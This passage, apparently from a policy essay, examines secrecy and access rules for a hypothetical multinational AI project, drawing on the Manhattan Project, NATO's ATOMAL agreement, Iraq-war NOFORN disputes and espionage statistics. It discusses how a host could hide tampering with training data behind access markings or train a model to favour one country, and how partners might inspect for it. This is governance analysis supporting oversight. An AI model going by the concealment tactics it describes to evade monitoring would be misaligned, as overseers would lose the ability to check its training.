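Petropoulos and colleagues come close to this distinction. They would keep outsiders out of the vault, but they want sharing to be the default inside the laboratory, and they would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as a "red flag" that could end a research programme. However, a cheating host would claim a security reason, so someone outside its control would have to judge whether the reason was genuine.

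Internal openness also carries a security risk. Juijn and colleagues budget for 3,000 staff, and if all of them could copy the weights, a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one. Brundage therefore suggests a trial of "internal segmentation", in which different groups would know different parts of the method, so a single leaker could reveal only one part. Yet he also wants staff to be able to quickly disprove any false claim their leaders make about the system, including claims about who has access to it. An engineer who knows one part of the method may be unable to tell whether a claim about another part is false. Brundage accepts that too much segmentation could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, in which case it might have to share its methods among the staff and rely on having more computing power than its rivals.

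## Compartments by task in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project divided its secret information into much smaller parts than Brundage proposes, while employing scientists from an allied country. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran it from September 1942, gave people access according to their jobs and, in principle, regardless of their nationality.

### Groves's system

The civilian committees that began American atomic research had used compartments since 1940, mainly in laboratories. The Army extended them to almost everything. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the Army enforced need-to-know by dividing staff into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work.

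Officials also broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no single person could make out the whole design. They told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that outsiders couldn't easily guess the purpose.

Most workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and generally did not know what their plant was making. Officials gave employees at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of the process and the product. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes badges that marked levels of access. Construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue badges, while senior scientists and engineers wore white ones and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Travel between sites required Groves's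 permission, and the museum describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project.

Sites that needed to exchange information did so under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves negotiated one with Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor research in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. The two sites could exchange information only if it would benefit the work at both. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and excluded certain information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago.

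A joint AI project could copy most of the Manhattan Project's division by task. One team would prepare the training data, another would write the training code, and a few named people would carry results between them. But a Dutch engineer on one team would not be allowed to check another team's dataset for tampering, because she wouldn't need it for her own work. Under a need-to-know rule, partners could check each other's work only if the project made checking part of someone's job.

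Groves applied the same rule to the politicians who paid for the project. By early 1944 it needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so officials briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives and, a few months later, four senators. Most other members of Congress did not know what they were funding. Albert Engel, a congressman on the committee that approved the spending, had heard rumours of waste. War Department officials talked him out of a visit in late 1943, and he didn't get inside a plant until May 1945, when he and four colleagues spent two days at the Tennessee site. Groves and his district engineer led the tour, and by the end the congressmen were convinced, perhaps rightly, that the money had been well spent.

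### Secrecy and "knitting"

Groves later called compartments "the very heart of security". In the same passage, which the National Counterintelligence Center quotes, he claimed that they also improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting". He wrote that the project existed to produce a specific product, not to satisfy anyone's scientific curiosity.

Groves gave an example in 1965, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. On his first visit to Chicago, the scientists were considering four or five ways of cooling a reactor, and within about an hour he ruled out all but two. He thought that scientists and engineers had to be forced to stop searching for perfection, much as a carmaker can't change the shape of a fender two months before the launch. He had made a similar point to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945),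 saying that he could build a bomb in about two years if he started again with what he then knew, but that "interference by suggestions from lots of people" might stretch that to between five and ten.

The cooling example gives Groves little support. He recalled favouring helium, but the chemical company DuPont later investigated it and went back to water. More importantly, a director can end a debate by making a decision and still let the staff read each other's reports. His story therefore supports firm management more than compartments, although people who can't see other teams' work presumably spend less time arguing about it.

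### The colloquium at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to accept an exception, insisting that his scientists needed weekly colloquia and other exchanges to solve difficult problems. Anyone with a white badge could attend his lectures on the project's progress. The exchange stayed "inside the fence", in the museum's phrase. Los Alamos was remote, military police guarded it around the clock, and censors read the mail.

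This wasn't open enough for Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse. After a month there, he decided that he would be more useful back at Westinghouse, and complained that the security policy meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". The openness also applied only within the site, and in the summer of 1943 Oppenheimer and his colleague Edward Teller worried about their poor links with the other laboratories.

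In a joint AI project run like Los Alamos, the Dutch engineer could hear at colloquia what the data team was doing and ask awkward questions about it. She could learn much less under Groves's ordinary rules. But speakers choose what to present, and a cheating colleague would leave out the documents she most needed to see.

### Did compartments delay the bomb?

The best-known critic of the system was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped Albert Einstein write the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," Szilard told a congressional committee after the war. He said compartments had kept people from realising that the country could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in one type of bomb. Nobody put two and two together, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment" (quoted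 by the National Counterintelligence Center).

The two facts were presumably how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how much a plant could separate. Someone who knew only the second might well have thought the idea hopeless.

British research makes Szilard's figure plausible, but the dates suggest that Groves's compartments were not the cause. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, which draws on the official British history, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls predicted in March 1940 that a reasonably small mass of uranium-235 would explode. By the end of that year, British researchers had also shown that industry could separate it. An American review reached similar conclusions only in November 1941, with the help of British reports. This twenty-month gap closed ten months before Groves took over, so if compartments caused it, they were the ones civilian committees had set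 up earlier. There may also be a simpler explanation, since Fakley notes that the Americans were working with less urgency in 1940.

Groves gave the senators a different explanation of the bomb's timing, though he wasn't answering Szilard directly. He said that the date depended on when the plants could deliver enough material, and that Los Alamos was only about three days late in being ready to test the bomb. Szilard could have accepted all of this, because if material was the bottleneck, realising too late that the plants were worth building would have delayed the bomb.

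Groves's estimate for repeating the project is better evidence against Szilard's figure. He thought a repeat would take about two years, compared with almost three the first time. If he was right, everything the staff had to learn under his command added about a year, so their ignorance of one another's results can't have added eighteen months. Groves was guessing and defending his own record, but his estimate suggests that Szilard's figure is too high for the period when the Army ran the project.

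Neither man was a neutral witness. Groves called Szilard "a distinct menace to our success", and in June 1943 he kept him under investigation despite "the barrenness of the results", as OSTI's *Leo Szilard* records. Less hostile critics gave no figure. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more responsible people should be free of the restrictions. Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, thought the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. The physicist James Franck conceded in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. (At Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, secrecy also put workers in danger, because nobody had told them how much of the material they could safely store together.)

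Historians have tended to tell the story through the scientists, especially those at Los Alamos. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) gives more weight to the rest of the project, and argues that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial, but only one of many critical components. This helps to explain why he and the scientists judged compartments so differently. Physicists noticed when ideas reached them late, while Groves was responsible for a direct workforce that peaked at about 120,000, most of whom could pour concrete or watch a dial without knowing what the plant was for.

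Compartments therefore probably slowed the research and did much less harm to the construction. They would probably slow more of the work in an AI laboratory, where a larger share of the staff are researchers and engineers who build on each other's results.

### The British and the sites they could enter

A need-to-know rule can exclude foreigners without mentioning nationality. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a civilian leader of the programme, set out the reasoning in a letter of 14 December 1942. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, describes his argument:

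1. The only reason to share military secrets with an ally is to help win the present war.
2. Britain is not producing nuclear material.
3. So telling the British how to produce it would not help them in the war.

Conant added that keeping further information in American hands would make secrecy easier to control. He also described plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb, as "strictly a U.S. invention". According to Wellerstein, Conant and his colleague Vannevar Bush suspected that Britain really wanted scientific and commercial advantages after the war, though the letter doesn't mention this. The next day Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, asked for clear instructions on what to share with the British.

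The argument would apply to anyone who had no work to do on plutonium, regardless of nationality, but the host had a large say in who did which work. The British could not get the information because they had no plants, and the partners later agreed that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources. The National Counterintelligence Center says the Americans used compartments as a convenient excuse for withholding information.

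Winston Churchill raised the matter with Roosevelt, and in August 1943 they signed the *Quebec Agreement*, which referred to pooling "all available British and American brains and resources". It provided for full exchange between people in the two countries who worked on the same section of the research, but for the design, construction and operation of large plants it provided only for "ad hoc arrangements". Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, points out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that this wording gave Groves what he needed to keep withholding information.

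Fakley and Wellerstein between them give a fairly clear picture of where the British could work:

| Place or programme | British access |
|---|---|
| Berkeley, California (separating uranium with magnets) | About 35 people, fully integrated with the Americans; most stayed until the end of the war |
| Gaseous diffusion (separating uranium as a gas) | Staff joined in the early months of 1944; all had left by the autumn |
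| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 19 people in existing groups, but none in the groups for plutonium preparation, chemistry and metallurgy |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | Almost none; James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, visited once |

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) says that British scientists went to every facility, but this can be true of Hanford only if Chadwick's visit counts. Their exclusion from Hanford fits both Conant's argument and the clause on large plants. The reason for the British withdrawal from gaseous diffusion is less clear.

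Despite these limits, Wellerstein says, the British learned a lot about plutonium through their work at Los Alamos, where six of them led joint groups. After the war, American law prohibited cooperation on weapon design, but Britain built its own weapons. Fakley reports that when the two countries compared their work in 1958, they found it remarkably similar.

The limits probably mattered more for monitoring. Under the Quebec terms, neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. To judge whether the Americans might be preparing to break that promise, the British would have wanted to know how much bomb material existed and when more would arrive. Their scientists could see a lot of the bomb design, but none worked at Hanford or in the Los Alamos groups that prepared the plutonium. Groves gave the British a copy of a progress report he had written for Roosevelt.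 Nothing suggests that he falsified it, but they had few people who could check it.

### What the compartments prevented

The project's investigators turned up about a hundred instances of espionage, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. They found no evidence of German or Japanese spying. The serious cases involved the Soviet Union, which was a wartime ally but had no part in the project.

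Some of these leaks came from sites without the Los Alamos exception. By February 1943 American agents knew that the Soviets were getting information from the laboratory at Berkeley. The following year a scientist there told Soviet officials how plutonium was made in reactors, although the laboratory's main production work was on uranium. He may have needed to know this for his work, or the information may have crossed a compartment boundary. Szilard maintained that "significant matters gradually leak through anyway". In Chicago, a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information by the time the FBI learned of him in April 1944.

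The most useful leaks, however, came from Los Alamos, and the project's investigators did not learn of them until after the war. The sources included Fuchs, a member of the British team, and David Greenglass, an American army sergeant.

The Fuchs and Greenglass cases both count against internal openness, though Fuchs's counts for more. A weekly colloquium gives a spy a summary of other people's work. But most of the British team worked on implosion (using explosives to squeeze the plutonium until it detonates) and on assembling the bomb, so Fuchs would have known valuable secrets under any rule that let him do his job. Greenglass, a machinist, probably learned little from the scientists' lectures. Los Alamos also held the design of the bomb, so Soviet intelligence would have wanted sources there however Oppenheimer organised the discussions.

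The Fuchs and Greenglass cases also count against using nationality as a filter, since a rule admitting only Americans would have kept out Fuchs but not Greenglass. It would also have kept out Frisch, who led the group that first demonstrated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and James Tuck, who suggested the explosive lenses that made a symmetrical implosion possible.

It is much harder to say how many leaks the compartments stopped. If a spy on a small team had little to pass on, the files show a minor leak or nothing, and nobody recorded what he would have stolen with wider access. The list of known spies may also be incomplete, because investigators missed the most damaging ones during the war. Comparing the sites doesn't solve the problem, because Los Alamos allowed more internal discussion than the others but also held different secrets and was unusually isolated. The project also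 vetted staff, censored mail and planted undercover agents, any of which could have prevented a leak that a historian might credit to compartments.

The case for compartments therefore rests mostly on the common-sense point that people can't pass on a file they have never seen. Compartments protect well against a spy on an outlying team, but poorly against one who works on the central problem.

Compartments also protect some secrets better than others. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union knowledge, but it still had to produce its own plutonium before it could test a bomb in 1949. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. A joint project therefore has a stronger reason to restrict the weights than Groves had to restrict most of his secrets. Few staff need a copy of the weights to do their work, so this restriction would disrupt the research fairly little. Restricting the training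 data would be more disruptive, because researchers use the data every day and the partners need it for monitoring.

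## How allies keep secrets from one another inside shared programmes

Groves kept British scientists away from plutonium production mainly by giving them no work there. Officials in a modern alliance can restrict access more directly, by marking a document with the nationalities that may read it. These markings have detailed rules, and American officials setting up a joint AI project would probably use them first.

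### What the markings do

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, lists their markings in its *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016). The strictest one for foreigners is NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". Nobody may pass NOFORN information in any form to a foreign government, organisation or person unless the agency that produced it agrees. The marking is separate from the level of classification, so one Secret document may be open to allies and another closed to them. It applies to everyone who isn't a US citizen, including green-card holders, whom export law treats like Americans.

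REL TO, short for "authorized for release to", permits release to named countries. A paragraph marked "REL TO USA, JPN" can go to Japan but is treated as NOFORN for everyone else. Release means giving the recipient a copy to keep. Another marking, DISPLAY ONLY, covers information that officials may show to the named countries without handing over a copy. A joint project could use the same distinction for training data, which the Dutch engineer needs to inspect but not keep.

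Combining information makes it harder to share. Each paragraph has its own marking, and the document takes the most restrictive one. If one paragraph can go to Japan and New Zealand and the next only to New Zealand, only New Zealand can receive the whole document. If any paragraph is marked NOFORN, neither country can receive it, although someone could still extract the releasable paragraphs and send them separately.

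A country stays on a paragraph's release list only if it may see every piece of information in the paragraph. If an American analyst adds one sentence marked NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) to a paragraph of British intelligence, the British are no longer allowed to read that paragraph. In a joint AI project, a training log that drew on several members' files could end up readable only by the host's staff, even though nobody decided to hide it.

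Another marking, ORCON ("originator controlled"), requires recipients to get the originator's permission before passing the information beyond the original distribution list. Officials can combine it with REL TO, so that Canada receives a report but has to ask before sharing it further. ODNI also tells originators to separate the substance of a report from its sources and methods, for example with a "tearline", below which the text is safe to share more widely. A joint project could put the result of a safety test below the line and the method above it. Its partners would then learn that a model had passed, but they couldn't judge whether the test was any good.

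Governments keep similar control over the secrets they share with one another. An older *Industrial Security Letter*, which gave guidance to American defence contractors, barred them from showing a foreign government's information to nationals of a third country, even permanent residents of the United States. The usual solution is to ask the government that supplied the information for permission.

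Suppose Britain stores a safety finding on the project's computers in Virginia. A cleared American engineer could read it, but her German colleague would need British consent, even with a green card. A Dutch engineer would need consent from Britain for British files and from Japan for Japanese ones. This would give the smaller members some power over files stored on the host's machines, but it would also let a member that had tampered with its own contribution stop most of its partners from inspecting it.

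Some American secrets are closed to foreigners regardless of what their government has agreed with Washington. The contractor rules on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, restrict classified American cryptographic information to US citizens, who must also hold a clearance, need the information for their work and attend a briefing. If a joint project protected its weights with classified American cryptography, foreign contractors could not examine how that protection worked. The founders in MacAskill's plan, who would each hold part of the encrypted weights, would want a system that their own experts could check.

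### NATO's nuclear information

NATO has the most developed rules for sharing very dangerous information among many governments. An agreement that members began signing in June 1964 lets the United States give nuclear information to NATO and its member states (the English text is on Likumi.lv, a Latvian legal database). Documents containing this information carry the word ATOMAL after their classification. Other members, including Britain, may contribute their own nuclear information on the same or similar terms.

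The details were also secret for decades. NATO declassified the security annex in 1998 and, in 2000, the annex listing what the United States could share, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Cooperation* (2013).

To see an ATOMAL document, a reader of any rank must be a national of a NATO member state, hold a security clearance and need the document for work. If the United States gives a document to NATO, nationals of any member state who meet these requirements can read it. If it gives the document to Germany, only Germans who meet them can read it, and Germany needs American permission to show it to Italy.

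Under ATOMAL, NATO's arrangement for sharing nuclear information, each person's own government decides whether to clear them. A joint AI project might do well to copy this, since Dutch authorities can look into a Dutch engineer's past more easily than American ones can. An American host would then have to trust Dutch standards. ATOMAL addresses the same problem by setting minimum standards for every country's investigations.

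The allies learn what they need to plan with American weapons and carry them, but not how to build them. The annex covers the numbers, locations, types and yields of the weapons available to NATO, their effects and safety features, how to fit them to particular aircraft or missiles, and how to recover one after an accident. The agreement does not allow the United States to hand over the weapons or their parts, and it excludes information about military reactors and naval propulsion.

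The United States keeps control of the information after sharing it. It can specify which categories of people may read a document and how widely the document may be distributed. Except in emergencies, recipients need its approval to copy anything classified Secret or Top Secret. Every year they must send the United States, through NATO's Secretary General, a list of the documents they received and where each one went, and certify that they have physically counted them. If a document is missing, they must investigate and explain what they have done to prevent another loss.

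NATO's own security agencies also inspect every recipient at least once a year. They report any faults within 30 days, with a copy to the United States. The recipient then has another 30 days to say what it has corrected. If the problem persists, the Secretary General can take it to the North Atlantic Council, where all members are represented, and propose a special inspection team. American security staff may also visit the allies' agencies to see their procedures.

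Under the agreement, sovereign governments accept serious intrusion, but nearly all of it concerns whether they are guarding American secrets. Nothing in the agreement lets the allies check whether the information they received was complete or true. On the American side, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5030.14* (2011) requires the chief or deputy chief of one group, which serves the Defense and Energy departments, to authorise every disclosure.

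If a joint AI project copied ATOMAL, NATO's rules for sharing nuclear information, the Dutch government would have to account for every document it held but couldn't find out whether the Americans had altered the training data. NATO's members already admit multinational inspection teams to their secure offices and answer for the faults those teams find. A joint project could use the same procedure to check the host, by sending a team to its data centre to look for unauthorised training runs. The host would object that the inspectors might learn its secrets, which would make such an inspection harder to arrange than a count of documents.

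Joining NATO doesn't automatically give a country access to ATOMAL information. Croatia completed its side of the process in January 2011, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. President Obama didn't send the necessary approval to Congress until September 2013, and the law then required a 60-day waiting period. He told Congress that joining the agreement would give Croatia "the same standing" on nuclear matters as the other parties. For more than two years, Croatia was bound by the agreement but could not receive American nuclear information under it. New members of a joint AI project could face a similar delay if the host's legislature had to approve their access.

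### British and Australian officers in Iraq

ATOMAL covers a narrow subject and took years to negotiate. In the Iraq war, by contrast, allies needed quick access to a large American archive that nobody had organised for sharing.

The archive was on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for information classified up to Secret, which American forces used for intelligence, orders and technical data. Bob Woodward's book *State of Denial* (2006), excerpted in the Nautilus Institute's *SIPRNET* (2007), describes how NOFORN restrictions kept British and Australian troops off the network while they were fighting beside the Americans. British pilots flying American F-117s and F-15Es could not read parts of the manuals for their own aircraft. In another case, British operatives gave raw intelligence to an American centre that merged reports from many sources. The centre marked the resulting report NOFORN,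 so the British could not see it.

The rules for combining information would produce the result in Woodward's story about the merged report if that report also contained American material closed to foreigners. The manuals are harder to explain, because a later Department of Defense pamphlet allows NOFORN on non-intelligence information in only two cases: naval nuclear propulsion and the government's policy document on disclosure. An aircraft manual is neither, so if the same rule applied during the war, someone had probably misused the marking.

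Woodward's account seems to rely heavily on Frank Miller, a White House official who was trying to open the network and was plainly frustrated, but people in other positions confirmed its main point. The Telegraph reported from a conference at which speakers complained that British and Australian air force officers had to leave the room during briefings. Colonel Allen Roby, of the US air force's intelligence directorate, agreed that the Americans had taken the allies' material and labelled it secret, "and then they weren't allowed to see it". In October 2006 the Australian prime minister, John Howard, publicly confirmed that the Pentagon had restricted his country's access, as Voice of America's *Australian PM* (2006) reported.

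The exclusion had begun before the invasion. Major General David Wilson, the senior British adviser at US Central Command in Florida during the planning, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry about doors that were closed to foreigners (described in Channel 4's *Inside US central command*, 2009). The basic claim of exclusion is therefore solid, but Woodward is the only source for the story about the pilots' manuals.

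Howard and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, complained to President Bush several times. In July 2004 Bush signed a directive under which NOFORN would no longer apply to the British and Australians when they were planning combat operations, training with Americans or working on counterterrorism. The Defense Secretary and the acting head of the CIA supported the directive.

The Pentagon responded by starting to build the allies a separate network. According to Woodward, SIPRNet held years of information that the military did not want to give them, and sorting through it could have taken years. At a meeting in January 2005, Miller read the president's order aloud to officials and officers. "You don't mean unfettered access," a three-star officer replied. Miller said that access meant access, and that the officer's own people had approved the document.

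It isn't clear exactly when this was fixed. Howard said in October 2006 that he had received advice that the information was now flowing, after "a lot of pushing", and added, "Even the President doesn't always get what he wants straight away." The journalist Greg Sheridan, in a 2006 book that the Nautilus Institute also quotes, wrote that Australian forces could now take battlefield information directly from American systems without asking, "within limits and protocols". Yet Government Executive's *NSA seeks to open classified network to allies* (May 2007) reported that the National Security Agency was still planning to open SIPRNet to four allies, and that this would be a significant change. The allies most likely got what they needed for current operations well before they got general use of the network.

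A leaked U.S. State Department telegram, *cable 06STATE83673* (2006), suggests that the solution was to give British, Australian and Canadian users access to all of SIPRNet except what was explicitly protected as American-only. Documents marked NOFORN would stay closed. If the cable is accurate, the Pentagon mainly changed the default, so that allies could read a file unless someone had closed it. That is a large improvement when most files are harmless, but an American official could still keep a particular file from the British by marking it NOFORN.

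The American president had personally ordered the access, his Defense Secretary supported him, and the countries asking for it had troops in the same war, yet it still took many months. In a joint AI project, a treaty clause promising partners access to the training data could be delayed in the same way if the host's security staff disliked it, particularly if the host had already filled the archive with unsorted files. The project would do better to write its records for all members from the first day, and make officials justify each exception, than to try to open a closed archive later.

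### What partners put up with

One plausible rule for predicting which exclusions partners will accept is that they accept being shut out of a system's inner workings if they can still operate it and have some remedy when things go wrong, but resist if they can neither use nor check it.

Both cases fit well with the idea that allies accept secrecy more readily when they still get the information they need to do their work. Under the ATOMAL agreement, allies don't receive the design of the bomb, but they learn how to carry it safely and plan around it. Governments keep joining, and Finland completed the process in June 2024. In Iraq, the Americans withheld information that allied officers needed for their daily work, and two prime ministers raised the matter with the president.

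The part about a remedy fits much less well. ATOMAL gives the allies hardly any remedy, since the United States decides what to share and nobody can order it to share more. They accept the agreement anyway, perhaps because the alternative is to have no information at all. In Iraq the allies did have a remedy, because their leaders could telephone Bush, and they complained loudly all the same. Access to a president seems to have affected how the dispute ended more than whether it started. A smaller partner with less influence might have had the same complaint and got nowhere. (Nor did Britain and Australia leave the coalition over it.)

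Neither case involves much checking. The officers in Iraq wanted to use American intelligence and don't seem to have suspected the Americans of deceiving them. The NATO allies rely on American information about weapons that they can't take apart. This is tolerable partly because both sides want the weapons to work when needed and not go off by accident.

An AI model is different because a partner can use it every day without noticing that it favours someone else. If the Dutch government could ask the joint model as many questions as it liked and got good answers, it might feel no more excluded than an air force that carries an American bomb. It would see little reason to complain, even if the host had trained the model to favour Washington in a crisis. The rule may therefore predict quite well what partners will tolerate, but it is a poor guide to whether doing so is safe.

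### Secrets from outsiders and secrets from partners

A host may keep a file from a partner's staff because it fears they will leak it to an outside enemy, or because it does not want the partner itself to know its contents. These reasons are easy to confuse, but better vetting or a safer building could address only the first, since even a partner that never leaked the file would still learn what is in it.

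Under ATOMAL, the clearances, document counts and inspections are there to stop leaks. The ban on transferring weapons and their parts is there to stop allies from using them to become nuclear powers, which an ally could do without leaking anything. The American motive for this ban isn't necessarily selfish, as many people who distrust American power would also prefer fewer countries to have the bomb. A clause on inventions is more obviously to America's advantage, because an ally that invents something using the shared information must let the American government use the invention for defence without charge.

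In Iraq it is harder to say which purpose mattered. American agencies could reasonably worry that a merged report would reveal one of their sources, but that worry makes less sense for the parts the British had supplied. Howard blamed "inter-agency jealousy", though he was not a neutral judge. The Nautilus Institute's *Australian-US intelligence relations* quotes John Negroponte, then the head of American intelligence, as saying in September 2005 that the United States had sometimes been "a bit too categorical" in withholding information from its allies, and that it needed to take more risk. This suggests that much of the exclusion was habit rather than a calculation about Britain or Australia.

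A partner denied access to a file can't tell whether the host marked it NOFORN out of habit, out of caution or to hide cheating. If thousands of innocent files had the same marking, a host could add documents favouring itself to the training data and mark the dataset NOFORN without attracting attention. The project could make this harder by requiring a written reason and an expiry date for every file closed to a partner, and by letting a small group from several member countries read the reasons and a sample of the files. The host would have to trust only that group, rather than the whole staff, not to leak.

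## Whether nationality identifies the people who would leak

The main defence of a nationality rule is that it prevents leaks. Its supporters reason that a government has influence over its own citizens that it lacks over other people. It can threaten their relatives, punish them when they come home, or ask them to help their country. Citizenship is also easy to check, while a proper background investigation can take months. If the people a rival government could pressure never see the weights, theft should become less likely.

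How well nationality identifies likely leakers depends on who would receive the secret. If the host fears that the Dutch engineer will report to the Dutch government, her citizenship is an excellent clue, because that government sent her. If it fears a leak to the Chinese or Russian government, her citizenship is much less useful, and it matters whether most people who spy for those governments are their own citizens.

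### Spies by birthplace

Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, listed 1,485 people whom the American authorities had identified as spies on US soil between 1990 and 2019. He works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Of the people he listed, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and the origins of 12 were unknown.

The list deliberately uses a very broad definition of a spy. More than half of the people on it had broken arms-export laws, and many of those were probably supplying Mexican drug cartels rather than a foreign government. Leaving out the arms-export cases gives a better picture, though the rest still include people who broke trade embargoes.

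| Birthplace | Identified spies | Chance of being one, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| Taiwan | 27 | 1 in 785,000 |
| China | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |

On these figures, someone born in China was about 42 times as likely as someone born in the United States to be an identified spy in a given year, which supports the rule.

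These rates are no use for judging an employee, though, because Nowrasteh divided the number of spies by everyone who lived in the country or arrived on a temporary visit, including children and tourists. At the Chinese rate, a laboratory with 1,000 Chinese-born staff would expect about one spy every 600 years. That estimate is implausibly low, because foreign services target people with access to secrets. A project would need to know how often people with such access leak, and Nowrasteh's data don't show this.

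The government also finds more spies where it looks for them. Nowrasteh counted 17 Chinese-born spies up to 2003 and 167 afterwards, which could reflect more spying, more searching or both. He quotes a former prosecutor, Mark Rasch: "If you're looking everywhere for spies, you will find spies everywhere." Some of the accused were probably innocent, since many high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). His count may also omit skilled spies who were never caught.

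For a joint project, the figures on friendly countries matter more. People born in Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands appear on Nowrasteh's full list less often, relative to their numbers, than native-born Americans do. But these countries send many tourists, which lowers their rates, and Nowrasteh warns that prosecutors may ignore spies from friendly powers. He cites Israeli spying in the mid-1990s, which the government considered significant but rarely prosecuted. The data therefore give a host little reason to single out allied staff, though they don't show that those staff are safe.

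Taiwan is an exception among the possible members. People born there are heavily over-represented on the full list, and 20 of the 41 Taiwanese-born spies were working for China. A rule admitting citizens of every member would have let in any of them who held Taiwanese passports.

### Whom the rule would miss

Nowrasteh counted 276 people who spied for China. Of these, 171 were born there, 65 were born in the United States and 20 in Taiwan. A rule against everyone born in China would thus have stopped 62% of them. A rule against Chinese citizens would have stopped fewer, since some of the 171 had presumably become Americans. (Without the arms-export cases the proportions are almost the same.)

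Those percentages come from a period when China could recruit from both groups. If a project announced that it would hire no Chinese citizens, Chinese intelligence would concentrate on the people the project did hire. The rule would still make recruitment harder, but it would prevent fewer leaks than those percentages suggest.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig 2017) describes how Tai-Shen Kuo, an American citizen with no security clearance, obtained secrets for China from two Defense Department employees. One of them, Gregg Bergersen, took Kuo's money and hoped for a job in a business that Kuo said he would set up in Taiwan. A nationality rule at the Pentagon would have admitted Bergersen, and Kuo didn't need access himself because he could get the secrets from employees.

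Herbig's study, published by PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre on personnel security, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 44 were born in the United States and 23 had been naturalised. Naturalised citizens were clearly over-represented, since they make up well under a tenth of Americans, but excluding them would still have left about two-thirds of the offenders.

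Her findings on motives help to separate the two ways a government might use its citizens. The appeal to loyalty seems real, since divided loyalties played some part for 17 of the 23 naturalised spies, compared with 13 of the 44 born in the United States. Joel Brenner, then a senior American counterintelligence official, said in response to an earlier study in the series that dual loyalty had not been a problem "on such a scale since the Revolution" (quoted in History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*).

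Coercion is much harder to find in the data. Herbig found nobody who started spying after 1979 mainly because of coercion, and 60% of the recent group had volunteered. She says coercion declined because the Soviet bloc could no longer hold people's relatives behind the Iron Curtain and because growing acceptance of homosexuality made blackmail less effective.

But all of her subjects were US citizens. A Chinese citizen with parents in Shanghai is in a position closer to that of someone with family in East Berlin in 1960. The decline of coercion among American spies is therefore weak evidence that China couldn't coerce its own nationals.

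People with divided loyalties can also leak to an ally. Ben-Ami Kadish was born in Connecticut, grew up in British Palestine and became an engineer at a US Army arsenal. Between 1979 and 1985 he took home about 150 classified documents for an Israeli official to photograph. They included material on the F-15 fighter that was closed to foreign nationals, but that restriction didn't stop Kadish, an American, from showing it to the official.

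### Fuchs, Hall and Khan

Klaus Fuchs, who passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union, offered his help in 1941, the year before he became British. He was never a Soviet citizen, so a check for Soviet citizenship would not have identified him. His past membership in the German Communist Party was more revealing than his nationality.

Theodore Hall was born in New York and arrived at Los Alamos at eighteen. In 1944 he approached the Soviets on his own initiative because he feared what an American monopoly on the bomb would lead to. Any nationality rule would have admitted him. Vetting might not have done much better, because a teenager with no debts and little history gives investigators little to examine. Limiting him to the information he needed for his work on implosion would still have left him with much of what he gave away. Only closer control over what he took out of Los Alamos, or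 whom he met on leave, could have made much difference.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who leaked from a joint project, is the strongest case for dividing access by nationality. In 1972 he began working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up together. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered to help Pakistan build a bomb. He left the Netherlands at the end of 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's enrichment centrifuges and of the firms that supplied their parts.

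A rule admitting only citizens of the three member countries would have kept Khan out. Proper enforcement of need-to-know might also have kept him away from the secrets. He was supposed to do less sensitive work, but his employer gave him secret German centrifuge documents to translate because he knew German. Better control of those documents would also have protected them from a disloyal Dutch citizen, whom the nationality rule would have admitted.

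A rule admitting only members' nationals would have stopped Khan but not Hall, and it would have stopped Fuchs only if Britain was not a member. Three cases chosen for their fame can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that the rule works best against spies who want to help their own country and poorly against those who act on political conviction.

### The cost in staff

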